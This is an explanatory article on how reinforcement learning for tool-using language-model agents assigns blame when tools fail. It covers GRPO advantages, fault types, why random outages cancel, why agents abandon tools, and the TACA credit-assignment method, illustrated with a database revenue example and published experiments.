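# Assigning blame between an agent and its tools when training tool-using systems

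## What does it mean to blame an agent for a tool's error?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as writing a search query or running code, and using the results to choose what to do next. Its tools are the things it calls that are outside the model being trained and whose output it reads, such as a database, a search engine, a code runner or another model that does part of the work (a subagent). Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. A tool failure can lower the reward for an attempt in which the agent did nothing obviously wrong, and the developers then have to decide whether the low reward should count against the agent. This is a special case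 of credit assignment, the general problem of working out how much each action contributed to an outcome.

Take an agent whose task is to report a company's total revenue for last year. The orders sit in a database table of 800 rows, and the amounts add up to $2.4 million. The agent reads the table through a query tool, which usually returns all 800 rows. Sometimes it returns only the first 400, with no error message, and those happen to add up to $1.1 million. The agent adds up what it has, reports $1.1 million, and is wrong by more than half. (Partial data is a fault that researchers do test for: *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a study of how agents behave when their tools break, includes it among its fault types.)

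### How one score changes the agent

An episode is one complete attempt at the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of language model training, describes the loop within an episode. The model writes text until it produces a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. A surrounding program runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues writing. An episode in the revenue task therefore contains the agent's query, then several hundred rows that the agent did not write, then its arithmetic and its answer. The agent receives a reward only at the end. Suppose the reward is 1 if the answer is $2.4 million and 0 otherwise.

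Agents are commonly rewarded only for their final answer. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained question-answering agents to use a search engine this way. The reward depended, for example, on whether the final answer exactly matched the known one, and the agent earned nothing for a well-phrased query in itself.

A reward of 0 is hard to interpret by itself, because the task may be one that almost every attempt fails. Training needs a comparison. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024, drops that network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used it to train a well-known reasoning model, and *TAPO* (2026), a paper on agents that search both text and images, calls it the de facto training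 algorithm in that field. The calculation is short. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage makes the actions of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the revenue agent makes four attempts. In attempts 1 and 2, the tool returns everything and the agent answers correctly. In attempt 3, the tool also returns everything, but the agent adds up the wrong column. In attempt 4, the agent writes a correct query, but the tool returns only 400 rows, which the agent adds up correctly. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Attempts 3 and 4 get the same advantage, even though the agent made a mistake only in attempt 3.

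GRPO then applies that number to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in the episode. In attempt 4, the correct query gets the same −1 as the wrong total. This problem gets worse as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. One wrong tool call on the third turn can therefore lead to the same penalty for dozens of correct actions after it.

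For each token the update works with a ratio ρ: the token's probability under the model as training adjusts it, divided by its probability under the model that produced the attempt. Both probabilities take as given everything earlier in the episode, including the tool's output. The procedure tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

averaged over tokens and attempts, where "clip" holds the ratio inside a narrow band around 1. With A = −1 the procedure pushes the token's probability down, and it stops gaining from further pushing once ρ drops below 1 − ε. A separate penalty, in the version that Jin and colleagues used, discourages the model from drifting too far from a fixed reference model.

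Because each attempt is compared with the group's average, the agent learns nothing from a task when a tool fault makes every attempt fail. If the database returns half the rows in all four attempts and the agent reports $1.1 million every time, every reward is 0, the average is also 0, and so every advantage is zero. A tool fault changes the agent's behavior only when some attempts in the group score higher than others, either because the fault didn't affect them or because the agent found a way around it.

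### Why nobody can train the database

An episode mixes text from the agent with text from its tools, and trainers leave the tools' text out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book of lessons from training runs, presents this mask as a table of ones and zeros. The agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer get a 1, so the update acts on them, while tool results and retrieved passages get a 0. Jin and colleagues included the same mask in their training formula. Retrieved text is left out because, as *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it does not come from the model and so reflects none of its decisions. Verma warns that without the mask, the agent would learn to predict the search engine's output as if that output were its own choice.

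The agent is still penalized under this mask. The 400 rows in attempt 4 are left out of the loss, but they stay in the text from which the agent worked out $1.1 million. The grader still scores that figure as wrong, and the −1 still applies to the agent's query and answer.

A training update adjusts only the agent's own parameters, so it doesn't change the database or the query tool. An engineer who reads the logs can repair the tool, and probably should, but the training run can't. "Blaming the tool" in training can therefore only mean sparing the agent some or all of the penalty. The remaining decision is which of the agent's actions training should make more or less likely.

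### Kinds of fault

Tool failures differ in ways that complicate that decision. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) draws two of the relevant distinctions, which are whether the tool's input was correct and whether the tool signals its error. It observes that most earlier work on recovering from tool errors assumed that a correct input guarantees a correct output and that errors come with a message. The paper's main experiment used a calculator that broke both assumptions. Asked for (2 + 3) × 5, it might return 21, 205 or −25, with nothing to mark the result as wrong.

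Sun and colleagues first distinguish tool errors by cause. A tool's output can be wrong because its input was wrong, because the tool is defective, or because the context was incomplete (a robot cannot plan around an object inside a closed cupboard). They classify an incomplete database as a fault of the search tool, so the 400 missing rows are a tool fault. If the agent had asked for the wrong year, the cause would have been its own input. They also hold that an output error matters only if it is large enough to damage the final result. For example, a missing row for a canceled order worth $0 would not change the revenue figure.

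Faults also differ in visibility. A loud fault produces an error message or a timeout. A silent fault returns a plausible result that is wrong, out of date or incomplete. Visibility tends to correlate with cause, but only loosely. Malformed inputs usually trigger an error message, and defects inside a tool often don't. Exceptions include a well-formed query for the wrong year, which fails silently even though the agent made the mistake, and an overloaded server, which fails loudly.

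In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately introduced both kinds of fault, a technique called fault injection. His loud faults were a timeout, a tool that disappears, and a renamed parameter. His silent fault let the call succeed, then altered the result while keeping its shape. It changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, replaced a field, or dropped one item from a list, which is a smaller version of the revenue example.

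Faults also differ in how long they last. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined whether a fault is visible with whether it persists, which gave four test conditions. A transient fault disappears when the agent tries again. If the fault is permanent, the agent has to find another route or, if there is none, stop and say so, which the benchmark counts as a success. But a grader that accepts only $2.4 million gives "the total cannot be established from these rows" the same 0 as a false total.

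The revenue task can produce most of the combinations:

| What happens | Cause | Visibility | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misspells a column name | Agent's input | Loud | Lasts until the agent changes the query |
| The agent asks for the wrong year | Agent's input | Silent | Lasts until the agent changes the query |
| The database times out under heavy load | Tool | Loud | Gone on retry |
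| An administrator has removed the table | Tool | Loud | Lasting |
| A dropped connection cuts the result to 400 rows | Tool | Silent | Gone on retry |
| The tool cuts every result to 400 rows | Tool | Silent | Lasting |

The wrong-year row and the two truncation rows can look identical in the log, each with a valid query, a tidy result and a wrong total. Telling them apart requires information from outside the episode, such as what the user meant or how many rows the table really has.

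### Three rules a trainer could follow

The simplest rule is to blame the agent for every failure, lowering its reward or advantage whatever the cause. This is the default if the trainer does nothing special. The reward that Jin and colleagues used has no term for the quality of the search engine, so a useless set of passages lowers the agent's reward as much as a useless query does. The rule requires no investigation and leaves the agent a reason to work around bad tools. But in attempt 4, it penalizes a query that was exactly right.

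A trainer can instead excuse tool failures by removing them from the training signal. Verma describes a similar, common setting that drops any attempt cut off by the output length limit, on the reasoning that the model should not be penalized for the interruption. For tool failures, this rule could work in at least two ways, which give different numbers. The trainer can delete attempt 4 before computing the group's average, or keep it in the average and then set its advantage to zero.

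| Attempt | Reward | Charge every failure | Excuse by deleting attempt 4 | Excuse by zeroing attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All rows, right total | 1 | +1 | +0.71 | +1 |
| 2. All rows, right total | 1 | +1 | +0.71 | +1 |
| 3. All rows, wrong column | 0 | −1 | −1.41 | −1 |
| 4. Half the rows | 0 | −1 | none | 0 |

Deleting the unlucky attempt makes the careless one look worse, because the careless one is then the only failure in a group that mostly succeeded. Either version also requires the trainer to know that the tool was at fault. This is easy with a timeout, but when the tool returns 400 well-formed rows, somebody has to compare them with the full table.

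The remaining rule is to blame the agent only for its own part in the error, which means judging each action in the episode separately. In attempt 4 the query was fine, so it should not be penalized. The final report is harder to judge. Whether it was a mistake depends on the visible history, meaning everything the agent could see when it acted. If the tool's response included the line "showing 400 of 800 rows", the agent reported a total despite the warning, and most people would call that its own mistake. Without such a line, the report was a reasonable reading of the available evidence.

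Even then, the agent may be partly to blame, since it could have asked the database for a row count before adding anything up. Whether to count skipping that step against the agent depends on how often the tool truncates its results, how much time or compute an extra query takes, and how bad a wrong total would be. This rule seems the most attractive of the three at first, but it is the only one that requires the trainer to have a standard for what a sensible agent would have done.

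### Three things "blame" can mean

So far "blame" has meant a training signal, a number that changes how likely the agent is to act the same way again. The signal is justified only by its effect on what the agent does afterwards. Even this narrow sense is somewhat ambiguous. Zhang warns against combining several quantities into one figure called "credit", including how well an action predicts success and how much it changed the result. The agent's query in attempt 4 scores poorly as a predictor of success because the episode failed, even though no better query for those rows was available.

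Engineers more often mean a diagnosis that guides repair. Sun and colleagues call this step "fault assignment" and place it between noticing a failure and choosing a remedy. If the input was wrong, the remedy is to correct it; if the tool was wrong, the remedy is to fix or switch the tool. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) divides the process more finely into the observable signal (such as a timeout or a contradiction between two results), the failure itself, and the inferred class of failure (such as a bad tool output or a bad plan). In the revenue task, the signal might be a count query that returns 800 when the agent holds 400 rows. The inferred class would be a tool-output failure, and the remedy would be to fetch the missing rows.

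In ordinary moral and legal use, blame is about desert, meaning who acted wrongly and who owes something to whom. If a bookkeeper signs off on half a ledger, people ask whether she should have noticed that the rest was missing, and they think the answer matters even if a reprimand wouldn't improve her next report. Whether a language model can deserve anything in this sense is a philosophical question, and developers can train one without answering it. A court considering the false $1.1 million would more likely focus on the companies involved, such as the database vendor, the agent's developer or the firm that relied on the figure.

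The three meanings can assign blame differently in a single episode. In attempt 4, the database caused the error by dropping half the rows, and the vendor may owe the company money for it. A trainer could accept both findings and still give the agent's report a negative advantage, solely because a row count is easy to run and she wants the next version of the agent to run one.

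## What does an agent learn if every failure counts against it?

A trainer who counts every failure against the agent will sometimes penalize a correct query because a server was down. The main defense of this rule is that random tool failures affect good and bad actions equally, so their effects on the agent cancel out over enough attempts. Failures that depend on the agent's choices, however, consistently push it away from those choices.

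### Why random outages cancel

PPO and GRPO are both policy gradient methods, which means that they adjust the agent's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward J. That direction is

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) × R ].

Here hₜ is the visible history at step t, aₜ is the action the agent takes, π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability it gave that action, and R is the reward for the whole episode. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. Training scales that change by R, and E is the average over episodes.

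Suppose now that part of the reward is luck, an amount L that depends on the state of a server but not on the action the agent chose. At each step it contributes the average of L multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(a | h), and the second average is always zero:

Σₐ π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h) = Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. As a result, adding or subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) proved that this also holds when the amount depends on outside events, such as jobs arriving at random in a queue, as long as those events don't depend on the action. The adjustment can still change the gradient's variance.

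A real outage is slightly different because it changes the result only of attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) analyzes a grader that wrongly fails a fraction q of correct attempts, and the same algebra applies to outages that strike at random. The expected gradient shrinks to (1 − q) times its noise-free value. If outages ruin a quarter of otherwise successful attempts, the average training update is three-quarters as large and points in the same direction.

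For example, suppose the revenue agent makes eight attempts and writes the same correct query each time. Six attempts succeed and two hit an outage. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. Across the eight attempts, the advantages sum to zero, so the query becomes neither more nor less likely.

In practice the eight queries would differ a little in wording. The two wordings that happened to hit outages would then get −1.73, and these penalties would cancel out only over many groups, as outages hit other wordings. The argument also assumes that advantages are computed only by subtracting the group's average, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which depends on every reward in the group. Sakib notes that this division can shift the expected update.

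### Failures that depend on the agent's choice

The cancellation stops when the agent can avoid the failure by doing something else. Say the agent can either call a tool or answer from memory, and calls the tool with probability π. The tool route succeeds with probability c and the memory route with probability d. If a single parameter θ controls π through the usual logistic curve, then

dJ/dθ = π(1 − π)(c − d).

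Outages now lower c. If a tool is up 90 percent of the time and always right when it is up, c = 0.9. With d = 0.6, training pushes the agent toward calling the tool. If uptime falls below 60 percent, training pushes the agent away from it. Nobody has to work out which failures were outages, because the rewards already reflect how reliable the tool is compared with the alternative.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, ran something close to this experiment when they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each of four search engines, one of which returned random passages. With that engine, the agent quickly stopped searching and got an average of 24 percent of test questions right across seven datasets. With the best engine, it searched a moderate number of times and got 43 percent right.

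The agent trained on a weak keyword-matching engine searched increasingly often during training, apparently to make up for poor results, and reached 35 percent. Counting failures against an agent therefore favors whatever raises its score, which with a mediocre tool may mean more queries rather than fewer. A trainer who excused every failed search would have removed much of the evidence that the random engine was useless.

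### When training tools are worse than the real ones

The agent learns how reliable its tools were during training, which may not be how reliable they are in use. Suppose a tool is always right when it is up, but is down half the time during training because the training cluster overloads it. Calling it then succeeds 50 percent of the time. If answering directly succeeds 60 percent of the time, the agent learns to answer directly. If the deployed tool is up 99 percent of the time, the agent gets 60 percent of its answers right when it could get 99 percent right.

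More training makes this worse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO with an unreliable grader. They defined J (not the expected reward above) as the chance that a good action earns a reward minus the chance that a bad one does, and found that bad actions die out if J is positive but take over if it is negative. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted grades, its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted. Here, calling the tool is the good action, judged by how the tool behaves in deployment, and J is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

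The example assumes that the agent gives up when the tool is down. If the outage produces a visible error and the agent then answers from memory, calling succeeds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 percent of the time, which is better than answering directly. An agent that discovers this fallback early should keep using the tool, but one that doesn't may stop calling it before finding out. The agent can't use this fallback when a fault is silent, because it has no sign that the tool has failed.

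Training can cause its own outages. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that runs its code in sandboxes, which are isolated computers. Training loaded so many large sandbox images at once that disks were about 95 percent full at peak times. The constant disk cleanup slowed the sandboxes, and timeouts spoiled 6 to 7 percent of attempts. A user running one sandbox would probably never encounter this problem.

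Training with a merely mediocre tool seems to do less lasting harm. When Jin and colleagues gave the agent trained on the keyword engine access to Google Search, its score on one set of hard questions rose from 28 to 50 percent. The agent still searched, so it could benefit from a better engine. They did not run this test on the agent that had stopped searching, which is the case of concern here.

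Training can also include fewer failures than the agent might meet later. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) reports that unstable web services made it nearly impossible to tell a weak agent from a bad environment, so the developers added automatic retries, stored results and backup data sources. These measures make training cleaner, but they also hide failures from the agent. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports that training with noisy instructions and tools raised the score on a noisy version of one benchmark from 13.3 to 20.5. On the clean version, the scores were about equal, at 28.6 without noise in training and 29.3 with it. The developers kept every task solvable despite the noise, so this result supports training on faults the agent can overcome, but not on faults that make the task impossible.

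### Small groups and long episodes

The cancellation argument applies to averages, but training uses small samples. GRPO often compares only eight attempts. Suppose four of them call a tool, which succeeds 75 percent of the time, and four answer directly, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. Calling the tool is the better choice, but in about a fifth of such groups the direct answers do better by chance, and the update pushes the agent away from the tool. In about another quarter, the two do equally well and the agent learns nothing about the choice.

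Chance can also give equally correct attempts different rewards. Sakib calculated that, for groups of eight correct attempts, a 2 percent rate of false failures produces spurious advantages in 15 percent of groups, and a 10 percent rate does so in 57 percent. In his training runs at the 10 percent rate, the figure was 55.8 percent. In a simulated back office where each eligible tool call had a 25 percent chance of a fault, he found that tool faults accounted for 33 to 38 percent of the variation in reward at the start of training and 44 to 53 percent at the end.

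Long episodes make the problem worse because each call is another chance for something to break. If each call fails independently with probability p, an episode with n calls has at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.05, that is 40 percent for ten calls and 99 percent for a hundred. If a failure makes the whole episode fail, it counts against every sound call in the episode.

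Even when noise only slows learning, the delay can be long. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyzed, the share of bad actions eventually falls as 1/t² over training time t if rewards are perfect, but only as 1/t if some good actions go unrewarded. Their late-stage formulas imply that if a quarter of good actions fail by bad luck, getting bad actions down to 1 percent takes about three times as long as with perfect rewards, and getting them down to 0.1 percent takes about nine times as long.

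### Random tool errors in a travel planner

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this noise an agent can tolerate. Their agent plans trips by looking up flights, hotels, restaurants and so on in a local database. A plan counts as a success only if it meets every commonsense rule (for example, no invented hotels) and every user requirement, such as a budget.

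The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 1,000 requests, with eight attempts per request. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They varied that chance from 0 to 10 percent between runs, kept everything else the same, and then tested the agents on tools that always worked.

Up to an injected error rate of 5 percent, the final success rate stayed close to the 48.2 percent that this model and reward reached without injected errors. At 10 percent, training was slower and less stable, and the agent did clearly worse on every measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that the errors left too few successful attempts to learn from. That seems plausible, since their demonstration episodes averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, a 5 percent error rate affects about 38 percent of episodes, and a 10 percent rate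 about 62 percent.

The set-up may also have made recovery unnecessarily hard. Each error was random, so repeating the call would usually have worked, but the error message made it sound as if the tool was gone. The published system prompt also tells the agent to treat all tool outputs as "authoritative and complete", so an agent that follows it has little reason to try again.

Ten percent is not a general limit. Sakib trained a smaller model with a 25 percent fault rate per eligible call, and it succeeded on 61.8 percent of tasks with faulty tools, compared with 56.4 percent for a model trained on clean ones. Many of those faults disappeared on a retry, and Sakib tested the skill they could teach, which was how to recover from a fault. Wu and colleagues tested only on working tools, where that skill doesn't help. They also didn't train an agent with tool errors excused, so their experiment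 shows that noise can hurt an agent penalized for every failure, but not that excusing tool errors would have helped.

### Reducing the noise without excusing the agent

A trainer can penalize failures and still remove some of the luck. Sakib did this by giving all eight attempts at a task the same schedule of faults, so that none was easier than the others. Final success with faulty tools rose from 61.8 to 66.8 percent on average, although the improvement in learning speed fell short of the standard he had set in advance. However, in more than half the groups, all eight attempts earned the same reward, so the agent learned nothing from them. That happened in only about 13 percent of groups when each attempt had its own faults.

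Mao and colleagues instead judged each action against the reward expected given the outside events that actually occurred. In a task that involved sending jobs to one of two servers, this cut the variance of the gradient 50-fold and raised the final reward by 33 percent. For tools, this would mean comparing an attempt that hit an outage with how the agent usually does in that same outage. The agent would still be penalized for handling the outage badly, but not for the outage itself. This requires that the trainer know about the fault and that the agent did not cause it, for instance by flooding the server with requests.

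The KAT-Coder developers use a looser version of this idea. During training, the network that predicts rewards has access to later turns and even the final result. These depend on the agent's actions, so the proof by Mao and colleagues doesn't cover them. If the network used this information to predict the outcome perfectly, every advantage would be zero.

Repairing the tools is less elegant but may matter more. The KAT-Coder developers found that the sandbox had caused at least one failure in about 16 percent of a sample of early attempts. They had first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, fixing the sandbox brought the error rate below 2 percent and made training collapses about ten times rarer. Some of the sandbox faults had corrupted the grader, so tool noise may not account for the whole improvement.

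## Why do some agents stop using their tools during training?

The effects of random tool failures cancel out on average, but failed episodes often contain systematically more tool calls than successful ones. An agent whose code crashes tends to rewrite it and run it again, so a failed episode can include many calls, and the penalty for the wrong answer applies to all of them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when this makes the total training signal on tool calls negative.

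The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python. Its accuracy on validation problems rose to 39 percent by step 200, then fell to 27 percent by step 500, below the 35 percent of a reference model without tools. The agent kept calling Python, in 68 percent of episodes before step 200 and 72 percent afterwards, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69 to 48 percent. The average number of calls rose from 1.1 to 2.0 in failed episodes and stayed at about 1.1 in successful ones.

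### When the credit for tool calls is negative

The training method was a version of GRPO that works with turns, where a turn is one stretch of text that the agent writes before a tool responds or the episode ends. It computes the average reward and the standard deviation over turns, so an episode with four turns counts four times. Say the successful episodes in a group have M⁺ turns in total and earn a reward of 1, while the failed ones have M⁻ turns and earn 0. The advantages are then

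A⁺ = √(M⁻/M⁺) for successful episodes and A⁻ = −√(M⁺/M⁻) for failed ones.

Every token that the agent wrote gets the advantage of its episode. Let m⁺ be the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in successful episodes, and m⁻ the same average in failed ones. Adding up the advantages of all tool-call tokens gives

M⁺m⁺ × √(M⁻/M⁺) − M⁻m⁻ × √(M⁺/M⁻) = √(M⁺M⁻) × (m⁺ − m⁻).

The square root is always positive. The total is therefore negative exactly when failed episodes contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. The success rate affects the size of the total but not its sign, as a group with three successes and one failure shows:

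| | Turns | Tool-call tokens | Advantage per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three successful episodes (2 turns and 20 tool-call tokens each) | 6 | 60 | +0.82 | +49 |
| One failed episode | 4 | 80 | −1.22 | −98 |
| Whole group | 10 | 140 | | −49 |

In the 3-billion-parameter run, failed episodes had more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones in 468 of 500 training batches. The average gap grew from 24 tokens before step 200 to 122 afterwards. A gap of 138 tokens also appeared on a dataset where the agent answered 78 percent of the questions correctly.

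A negative total doesn't by itself mean that the agent will call tools less often. Suppose the failed episode in the example consists of three equally long calls and then an answer. The first calls of all four episodes add up to about +16, and the two later calls in the failed episode add up to −65. This update favors starting with a tool and discourages calling it again after something has gone wrong. The same parameters produce both kinds of call, so the penalty on later calls may also discourage first calls, but the total doesn't show by how much. The total also counts all tokens equally, although an update barely changes the probability of a token that the model was already almost certain to write. Both points are consistent with a run in which the agent kept calling Python but got worse at it.

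### Long episodes and repeated calls

The size of the penalty also depends on how training combines episodes of different lengths. Averaging over all tokens in a batch gives a long episode more weight than a short one. Suppose each successful episode in the example is 100 tokens long and the failed one is 800. The average credit for tool calls is then +0.09 per token if every episode counts equally, but −0.04 if every token does.

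*When Credit Turns Against Tools* compares the two averages on the same 500 batches. Weighting by length turned the credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6 percent of the batches and from negative to positive in 1 percent, which raised the share with negative credit from 8.2 to 80.8 percent. However, equal weighting is not a neutral standard, because the policy gradient adds up every action in an episode without dividing by the episode's length. Giving all episodes equal weight would therefore understate what the agent did wrong in long failures.

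Failed episodes are long partly because errors lead to retries. At the end of the run, the agent called Python again on the next turn in 89 percent of cases when its first call failed, compared with 12 percent when the call worked. It wrote a median of 2,048 further tokens after a failed first call and 107 after a successful one. Retries were more common in failed episodes for all four models tested.

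Training can penalize a retry that worked. If the revenue agent's query times out, and the agent sends it again, gets all 800 rows, and then adds up the wrong column, the successful retry shares the penalty for that mistake. Retries in successful episodes do get positive credit, but retries occur disproportionately in episodes that fail.

### Changing the credit for tool calls

The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), keeps the ordinary reward and adds three adjustments around the point where the agent switches from reasoning to calling a tool.

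Advantage Projection removes the negative total. For each task, it averages the advantage over all tool-call tokens in the group. If the average is negative, it raises each token's advantage by the same amount to bring the average to zero. In the example, the average is −49/140 = −0.35, so the advantage of tool-call tokens rises from +0.82 to +1.17 in successful episodes and from −1.22 to −0.87 in the failed one. The gap between successful and failed episodes stays the same, and the advantages for the agent's reasoning and answers don't change.

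Decision Contrast scores the choice between calling a tool and answering directly. It takes the average reward of the attempts that used a tool, subtracts the average reward of those that didn't, and shrinks the difference if either group is small. Training adds the result to the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. If four of five attempts with the tool succeed and one of three without it does, the difference before shrinking is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47 in the tool's favor. With a broken tool, the difference would probably favor answering directly. Advantage Projection, by contrast, cancels negative credit for calls to useless tools as well as good ones.

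Supervised Replay stores tool calls from episodes that ended in a correct answer and trains the agent to reproduce them in their original context. This keeps working examples in the training data even if the agent's new calls get worse.

TACA scored higher than turn-based GRPO in every comparison of averages:

| Model and task | Turn-based GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, mathematics | 13.6% | 15.2% |
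| Qwen, 1.5 billion, mathematics | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen, 3 billion, mathematics | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, mathematics | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, coding (unit-test score) | 42.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, simulated online shopping | 56.8% | 67.2% |

The researchers also removed each part in turn from the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics agent. Its accuracy fell from 33.2 percent to 30.3 without Advantage Projection, 30.6 without Decision Contrast and 30.2 without Supervised Replay. Each part seems to contribute about equally, and any two together still beat turn-based GRPO. These results only partly support the diagnosis, because replaying good calls would probably help an agent with weak coding skills whatever caused the weakness.

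The models are small, and the researchers leave variation between training runs to future work, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. More importantly for assigning blame, a failed call in the mathematics experiments usually meant that the agent's own Python code had crashed or exceeded a three-second limit. Most of these failures were therefore errors in the tool's input, and the researchers did not deliberately break the tool. The same arithmetic would apply if an outage made the agent retry several times and then fail, but nobody has shown how large the effect would be.

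### Giving up on the tool altogether

The same paper contains a clearer case of abandonment. For comparison, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReTool, an earlier method for teaching agents to run code. Over the first 100 training steps, this agent called Python in 1.5 percent of episodes, compared with 76 percent under TACA. In 73 of those steps it made no calls, although the prompt required it to run code at least once before answering.

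The agent that avoided Python got 49 percent of its training problems right, and the one that used it got 48 percent, so the problem was not visible in their training scores. On the six test benchmarks, the agent that avoided Python averaged 28.6 percent, while the other averaged 33.2 percent.

A likely reason is that the model started out bad at using Python. Before training, prompting it to use the tool cut its average accuracy from 21.0 to 5.5 percent. Avoiding the tool therefore raises the reward at first, and training can push the agent away from Python before it has learned to write code that runs. Recovery is slow because the policy gradient contains the factor π(1 − π), where π is the probability of a call. This makes the update about 17 times weaker when π is 1.5 percent than when it is 50 percent. A group with no calls also provides no comparison between using the tool and avoiding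 it.

Rewarding tool use early in training can keep an agent from abandoning its tools. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct answers stayed near one tool call per question. Another model was first rewarded for the tool calls themselves, and it kept making three to five calls per question after those rewards ended.

### Avoidance and justified distrust

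An agent that stops using a tool has learned something useful if the tool doesn't help. Finding out whether it helps requires comparing the agent's performance on the same tasks with and without the tool, after the agent has had a fair chance to learn how to use it.

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, ran a version of this test. Their agent answered questions about the positions of objects in photographs and could zoom in on part of an image. During training, the share of attempts that used the zoom fell from about 20 percent to 2 percent, while accuracy rose to 59.2 percent. An agent that could never zoom, in training or in testing, reached 58.1 percent. Bonuses for using the tool greatly increased calls but only slightly improved answers. The decline was probably reasonable here, although early practice with the tool may have helped a little. It also wasn't simply the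 result of a penalty on long episodes, because Kim and colleagues excluded attempts that ran out of turns instead of counting them as failures.

A similar tool gave a less reassuring result in Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two image models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers, and tested them at regular intervals both with and without a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. The difference in accuracy is

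G = gain − harm,

where gain is the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right with it, and harm is the share for which the reverse is true. For example, if the tool fixes 8 answers in 100 and spoils 5, then G is 3 percentage points. A model can spoil an answer even without calling the tool, because the tool's description in the prompt may distract it.

Harm from the tool fell throughout training in both models. Gain from the tool rose early and then leveled off in one model, and declined in the other. Most of the improvement came from answering better without the tool. By Ma and colleagues' measure, changes in the tool's effect accounted for 30 percent of the total change in one model and 22 percent in the other. They concluded that training had taught the models to avoid harm from the tool, but not to master it.

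Gain has to shrink somewhat as a model improves, because fewer wrong answers remain for the tool to fix. Ma and colleagues therefore looked at questions that the 7-billion-parameter model could not answer without the tool either before or after training. With the tool available, the model still got 370 of these wrong, and it hadn't called the tool in 271 of those cases. They examined 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. That looks like harmful avoidance, although a call would not necessarily have produced the right answer. When the model did use the tool and still failed, it had cropped the wrong part of the image about half the time.

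A simple bonus didn't solve the problem. When Ma and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that used the tool, the 7-billion-parameter model fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. The bonus mostly made the model call the tool more often, whether or not the question required it.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of avoidance, because the missed calls may be concentrated in a few hard questions. An agent can also learn to avoid a tool in the wrong circumstances. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents can choose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt when those cues usually accompany a certain kind of task. The effect largely disappeared once the correlation fell below about 80 percent. Rewarding agents for using tools only when needed, as judged by another language model, removed the effect. Similarly, if a tool's outages during training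 happened to coincide with one type of request, an agent might learn to avoid the tool for those requests, even after it was repaired.

Rewarding only the outcome doesn't always reduce tool use. In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), removing the penalty for excessive calls increased tool use sharply on knowledge questions and slightly on mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect if agents use tools more where they help more, since a model can often do arithmetic unaided but can't reason its way to a fact it never learned.

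### A collapse that only looks like avoidance

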